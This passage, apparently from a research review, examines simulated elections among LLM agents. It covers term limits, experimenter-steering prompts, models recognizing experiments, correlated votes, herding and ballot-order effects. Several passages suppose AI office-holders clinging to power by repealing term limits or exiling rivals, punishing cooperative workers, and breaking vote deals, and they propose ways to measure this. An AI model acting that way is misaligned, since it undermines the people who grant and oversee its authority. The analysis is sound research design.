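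A term limit avoids this problem because a manager's last term can come in the middle of the game. Suppose groups play 40 rounds, with an election every five, and agents in half of the groups can serve at most two terms in total. In those groups, a manager who wins the first two elections serves its final term in rounds 6 to 10, with 30 rounds still to go. The experimenters could compare it with second-term managers in the other groups, who can run again. If the term-limited manager contributes less, or punishes cooperative workers to save its own tokens, the hope of re-election was probably restraining the others.

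Even then, a manager in its final term has some reason to behave, because it will become a worker again and the next manager could punish it for what it did in office. The experimenters could test for this by having some managers leave the game after their final term. They should also pay the manager a salary in some groups, since a manager gives up little when it loses an unpaid office.

A term limit would also help explain why the third worker in LLM Economist's three-worker society was 25% behind. If each worker could serve only once, the third would have to take office by the third year. A ban on consecutive terms wouldn't be enough, because the two dominant workers could keep taking turns. If the third worker's utility rose once it took office and the others' fell, the planner's choices probably caused the gap, and tyranny would be the better explanation. If it stayed 25% behind even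 while it controlled the taxes, the better explanation would be lower skill.

The same design could measure rule-bending through agents' actions. In Rehm's fishery, where agents already vote on binding laws, experimenters could add an elected office with a term limit that the agents can repeal. They could then count how often incumbents propose repealing the limit or exiling a rival, compared with agents who don't hold the office. If incumbents with neutral personas made these proposals more often, that would be much better evidence of a will to keep power than speeches about it.

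## How far do these results tell us about the models rather than the set-up?

Few election experiments vary the model, the prompt and the rules of the game one at a time, so it's often unclear which of them produced a result. Several such doubts apply to nearly all simulated elections, and how much they matter depends on whether the aim is to learn about people or about AI agents.

### Motives that came from the prompt

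Researchers told the candidates in Storhampton to win and the agents in the Hierarchical Game to maximize their own earnings. They also gave some agents in AgentElect and Democracy-in-Silico selfish or power-hungry personas. These aims are therefore not evidence about the models, though the way the agents pursued them may be.

The simplest control keeps the office, its powers and its pay the same but gives the office-holder a neutral prompt. The experimenters also need to test greedy and neutral agents who don't hold the office. In an invented example, agents with a greedy persona catch 12 tons of fish as leaders and 11 as ordinary members, while neutral agents catch 7 and 6. The persona then adds 5 tons and the office only 1. Researchers who looked only at the greedy leader might attribute its 12-ton catch to the power of the office.

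*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) makes the general point that seeing a pattern doesn't tell us which rule produced it. To find out, one has to change the suspected cause, see whether the pattern changes too, and repeat this with other models and wordings.

Scripted motives are easiest to defend when they are the subject of the experiment. A study of whether voters can spot a selfish candidate, for example, has to include one. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a review whose latest version dates from September 2026, accepts this. It assesses 576 simulations from 350 papers against the six standards that PIMMUR stands for. By these standards, making most agents selfish would spoil a general study of behavior in a public goods game, but it would be fine in a study of how selfish people play one.

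To estimate how often prompts steer agents, the reviewers gave six recent models the prompts and stated goal of each study and had them judge whether anything in the prompts could push agents toward the behavior the researchers wanted to observe. On average, the models found such steering in 50.6% of cases, but GPT-5.6-Terra found it in 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 27%. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models agreed only moderately with human readers. They also tended to count personality traits as steering, while the human readers thought those traits were legitimate. The true share could therefore be well above or below 50.6%.

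A single instruction in the prompt can substantially change a simulation's results. In a simulation of how fake news spreads, the original prompt told agents to "demonstrate" confirmation bias, the human tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. When the reviewers reran the simulation without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the fake news fell from 56% to 33%.

### Agents that recognize the experiment

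People in psychology experiments sometimes guess what the researchers hope to find and act accordingly. Language models may do the same, since their training data includes many descriptions of famous experiments. The reviewers showed the same six models the original instructions from each study and asked them to infer what it simulated and what outcome the researchers expected. Three models then judged the guesses and rated 65.2% of them correct.

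The models recognized 91% of public goods and common-pool resource games, 44% of simulations of group deliberation and collective choice, and 25% of open-ended agent societies. These percentages are rough because each group contains only 10 to 28 studies. Still, the Hierarchical Game and AgentElect are games of the type the models recognized most often, while Smallville is an open-ended society.

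The rate was 50.8% in an earlier pilot with models such as GPT-4o, and the reviewers conclude that the problem gets worse as models improve. That seems likely, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so some of the increase may come from differences in which studies were reviewed.

Recognizing an experiment doesn't necessarily change what an agent does in it. To find out whether such flaws affect results, the reviewers reran five studies without the features they objected to. The five included the one on fake news, but none simulated an election. One tested a theory from social psychology that groups of three settle into stable patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. In the original study, the prompt listed who liked whom, and agents sometimes cited the theory in their reasoning. When agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, the share of groups that fitted the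 theory fell from 61% to 34%.

Herding also weakened, and in some versions vanished, when agents learned each other's opinions through discussion rather than from a count in the prompt. In a game of telephone, messages changed faster once the reviewers removed an instruction to pass them on "as accurately as possible". The fifth result held up even when agents couldn't see how many friends the others had. A few agents in a growing social network still ended up with far more friends than the rest.

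According to the review's abstract, such effects often "vanish or reverse", but in these reruns they mostly shrank. The reviewers also picked studies with known flaws, so four failures out of five is not an estimate of the failure rate across the field. In election simulations too, both an instruction and a recognizable design can produce a large part of an effect.

One reply is that some features of the experiment seem to have little effect on the agents. When Seyedin and colleagues told agents that the other players were human, AI, a mixture or unknown, five of the six models cooperated 96–100% of the time in every version. But rates that high leave little room for change, and the agents could still recognize the game. A better test would disguise the Hierarchical Game by keeping its payoffs but describing the players as five shops that pay into a joint advertising budget. The experimenters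 could then check whether models still recognize the design and whether they vote differently.

### Why five copies are not five voters

A majority can be right more often than a single voter, but only if the voters don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five voters correctly judges whether an incumbent governed well 70% of the time. The majority is right 84% of the time if they judge independently, but only 70% of the time if they are copies that always reach the same verdict.

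The difference is even larger after a unanimous vote. Five independent votes against the incumbent would make it almost 99% likely that the incumbent had governed badly, but if the voters were copies that always agree, the probability would stay at 70% because four of the votes would add no information.

Most groups fall between these extremes. A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that a group of k voters is worth:

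effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between the voters' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. With five voters and φ = 1, the result is 5/5, or one vote. With φ = 0.5, it is 5/3, or about 1.7 votes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured φ, the correlation between models' errors, for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. On this and two similar tasks, panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their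 errors had been independent.

Mixing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. The most correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more similar errors, so errors may become more similar as models improve.

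Giving agents different personas doesn't fully stop them from answering too much alike. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-6-sol the personas of 640 Koreans. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of answers to a survey question 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real people matched in the same way.

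Votes become still more alike when voters can see how others have voted. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), agents read the titles and lyrics of unfamiliar songs and chose which to recommend. In some runs, they also saw how many recommendations each song already had, with the most popular at the top. In all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents in these runs predicted later popularity better than did the songs' appeal to agents who chose independently. In a similar experiment with people, popularity moved back toward independent taste over time in 15 of 16 runs, but with the models it showed no consistent tendency to do so. The comparison is loose because the people listened to real songs and decided which to download.

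*Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025) found herding in actual votes. Models answered hard science questions and then voted for the best answer. The answer that got the first vote won 54.1% of the time when votes were hidden and 67.8% when the models could see them. A vote in an open chat, as in the AI Village, may therefore exaggerate the winner's support. A secret ballot would avoid this, but it wouldn't stop models from voting the same way because they think alike.

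The main objection to applying these results to elections is that most of the studies used questions with one correct answer for everyone. Voters in a simulated town can have different interests and experiences. An agent the manager has rewarded and one the manager has punished have different reasons for their votes, even if they run on the same model. Running the Hierarchical Game with deliberately bad managers would help measure the relevant correlation by showing whether voters tend to overlook the same bad records.

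For now, counting each election as one observation is safer than counting each voter, because a hundred agents in one Storhampton run are closer to one observation than to a hundred.

### The order of the ballot

In 2024, rearranging the ballot could still change a model's vote a great deal. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared 180 students in Zurich with equal numbers of voters played by GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2. Each voter chose five of 24 city projects. When the researchers reversed the list, LLaMA-2's ranking of the projects bore almost no resemblance to its original one (the correlation was −0.2, where 1 means the same order and −1 the opposite). GPT-4's ranking was more stable, but it changed noticeably when the researchers reversed only the projects' ID numbers. Neither model simply preferred the top of the list. Every agent gave a convincing reason for its choices,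 so reading the explanations would not have revealed the problem.

The models' results also depended more on the type of ballot than the students' did. Across four voting methods, such as ranking projects or dividing ten points among them, the average correlation between results was 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2.

More recent studies have found smaller effects of order. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), Jev, a model designed for making choices, was tested on pairs of statements in both orders. Reversing the order changed its choice in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, and the direction of the bias depended on the question. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), models ranked five answers. They ranked an answer first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, depending on its position in the list, when 20% would mean no bias.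 *CCD-Bench* (2025) found only a mild preference for the first of ten options across 17 models. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), choices shifted toward the front of the list as the number of options grew, so order bias is a greater risk with longer lists.

An effect of 8.5% can still matter in a small group. If each of five voters independently had an 8.5% chance of changing its vote when the two candidates swapped places, there would be a 36% chance of at least one change, which could decide a close election. If the five voters were perfect copies with the same ballot, they would all change together, and even a 5–0 result would flip 8.5% of the time. An easy remedy is to show each voter the candidates in random order, as AgentElect did.

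### Wording, and voters who change their minds

Wording is harder to deal with, because every prompt has to be worded somehow. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants the highest payoff, written either as a paragraph or as a bulleted list. GPT-5.2 agents with the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those with the paragraph.

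The largest gap between formats was about as big for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 1 point for DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who had tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that format doesn't matter. By contrast, changing how the prompt presented the game's history usually affected GPT-5.2 by less than 10 points. These experiments measured cooperation rather than votes, but so does the Hierarchical Game, and a study that uses one version of each prompt can't rule out an effect of this size.

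Votes can also depend on the instructions. In one case in *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), a model voted differently on behalf of the same person depending on whether its prompt described the role of a delegate, who follows the person's wishes, or a trustee, who looks after the person's long-term interests.

It would be unreasonable to reject every simulation for this reason, since surveys of people are also sensitive to wording. Ye and colleagues argue that simulations need their own standard checks for such problems, like those other fields have developed. In their view, a study that only suggests a hypothesis needs a few checks, while one that recommends a policy needs many, on several model families.

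The agents' agreeableness is another reason to distrust their votes. Its clearest sign is the near-unanimous approval in Emergence World. But an agent that changes its mind isn't necessarily giving in to others. Jang and colleagues had six agents debate a policy question, three on each side, and privately asked for their positions before the debate and after each of three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of the GPT-6-sol agents changed sides, depending on the question. The researchers then repeated the debates with agents that saw only their own earlier statements. In five of six models, the groups reached nearly the same final positions as in the original debates.

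The swing in Storhampton's polls may likewise have had little to do with the campaign.

Jang and colleagues also found that agents changed sides much less often after restating their starting position in a single line. Removing the agents' own statements from the prompt undid this effect, while removing a like-minded agent's statements did not. This suggests another explanation for incumbents' success in the Hierarchical Game. Voters there had the full history of the game in their prompts, presumably including their own past votes. If a past vote works like a restated position, agents may re-elect a manager partly because their prompts show that they voted for that manager before. Hiding each voter's past votes would be a simple test.

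### Would newer models vote differently?

Most of the elections with detailed results used models that have since been surpassed, such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of AgentElect or the Hierarchical Game with the leading models of late 2026.

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) suggests that the choice of model matters a lot. The study simulated 100 agents in a Nepalese tourist town, changing one thing at a time and keeping the same random starting conditions. Replacing the language model changed every outcome measured, while removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect. However, the memory test used only six pairs of starting conditions, so it could have missed modest effects. Voters who judge an incumbent by its record would also need memory more than shoppers do.

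It's hard to predict how newer models would change the results. In the song experiment, more capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when popular songs were at the top. But other problems have persisted. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) tested how well models reproduce public opinion from people's demographic and political profiles. GPT-6.1-Sol produced the most extreme simulated public of any model, and party loyalty largely determined each simulated person's views. Neither result shows whether a newer model would keep more of its deals over votes or be quicker to remove a bad manager.

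### What the results can support about human politics

Conclusions about human politics require agents to vote like people in the respects that matter for the question, and often they don't. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026), 98.2% of the simulated Californians voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, compared with 58.7% of real voters. The simulation got the winner right in only five of nine states. *General Decision Models* (2026), which used a newer type of model and about 330,000 voter agents, predicted the winner in each state well but still misjudged the vote shares and kept a partisan lean.

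We would expect the California result if the model gives nearly every persona the most likely answer. If 59% of a group prefer one party, and each simulated member votes as the typical member would, the party gets close to 100% of the vote. A party with 59% can lose the next election if a sixth of its voters defect to its rival, but a party with 98% would have to lose about half. Simulated voters who are too uniform could therefore make incumbents look much safer, and so less accountable, than they are with human voters.

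Differences between simulated groups are unreliable as well. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, such as older and younger people, Jang and colleagues' personas got the direction of the difference right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with 10 ties. Models can also take personas too literally. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 agents personas based on the students' own survey answers, and the agents voted for projects in their own district and favorite category more often than the students did.

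Simulations reproduce average effects better than they reproduce the variation in people's responses. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.915 between the main effects in one of its simulations and those in human experiments, although the agents' responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's. A simulated election can therefore suggest a hypothesis, for example that paying a manager leads to more vote-buying. It can also help researchers design an experiment with people, but it can't replace that experiment.

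### What they can support about AI agents with real authority

Conclusions about AI agents don't require the agents to resemble people. The PIMMUR reviewers say that their standards don't apply to studies of whether a group of machines behaves in a certain way. In such studies, some of the flaws above become findings about the agents. If a company lets five copies of a model elect a coordinator, their judgments will be correlated as they are in the simulations, so the company shouldn't treat a 5–0 vote as five independent approvals. Scripted motives are also less of a problem, since businesses do give their agents goals such as increasing revenue.

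The results carry over to a real office only if the model, the instructions and the powers of the office match. The age of the models therefore matters more here than their lack of human likeness. A result for GPT-4o can't be assumed to hold for other models, and because models are sensitive to wording, it may not hold even for GPT-4o with a different prompt. Recognition is also a problem, because an agent that shares generously when it recognizes a public goods game might not do so when it controls a real budget and the situation doesn't resemble a textbook example.

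In the existing experiments, some agents broke deals over votes and some groups split along arbitrary labels, which shows that both failures are possible and is reason enough for designers to guard against them. The experiments can't show how often an AI agent with real authority would do such things. To estimate that, a company would have to test the model it plans to use, with several versions of its planned prompts.
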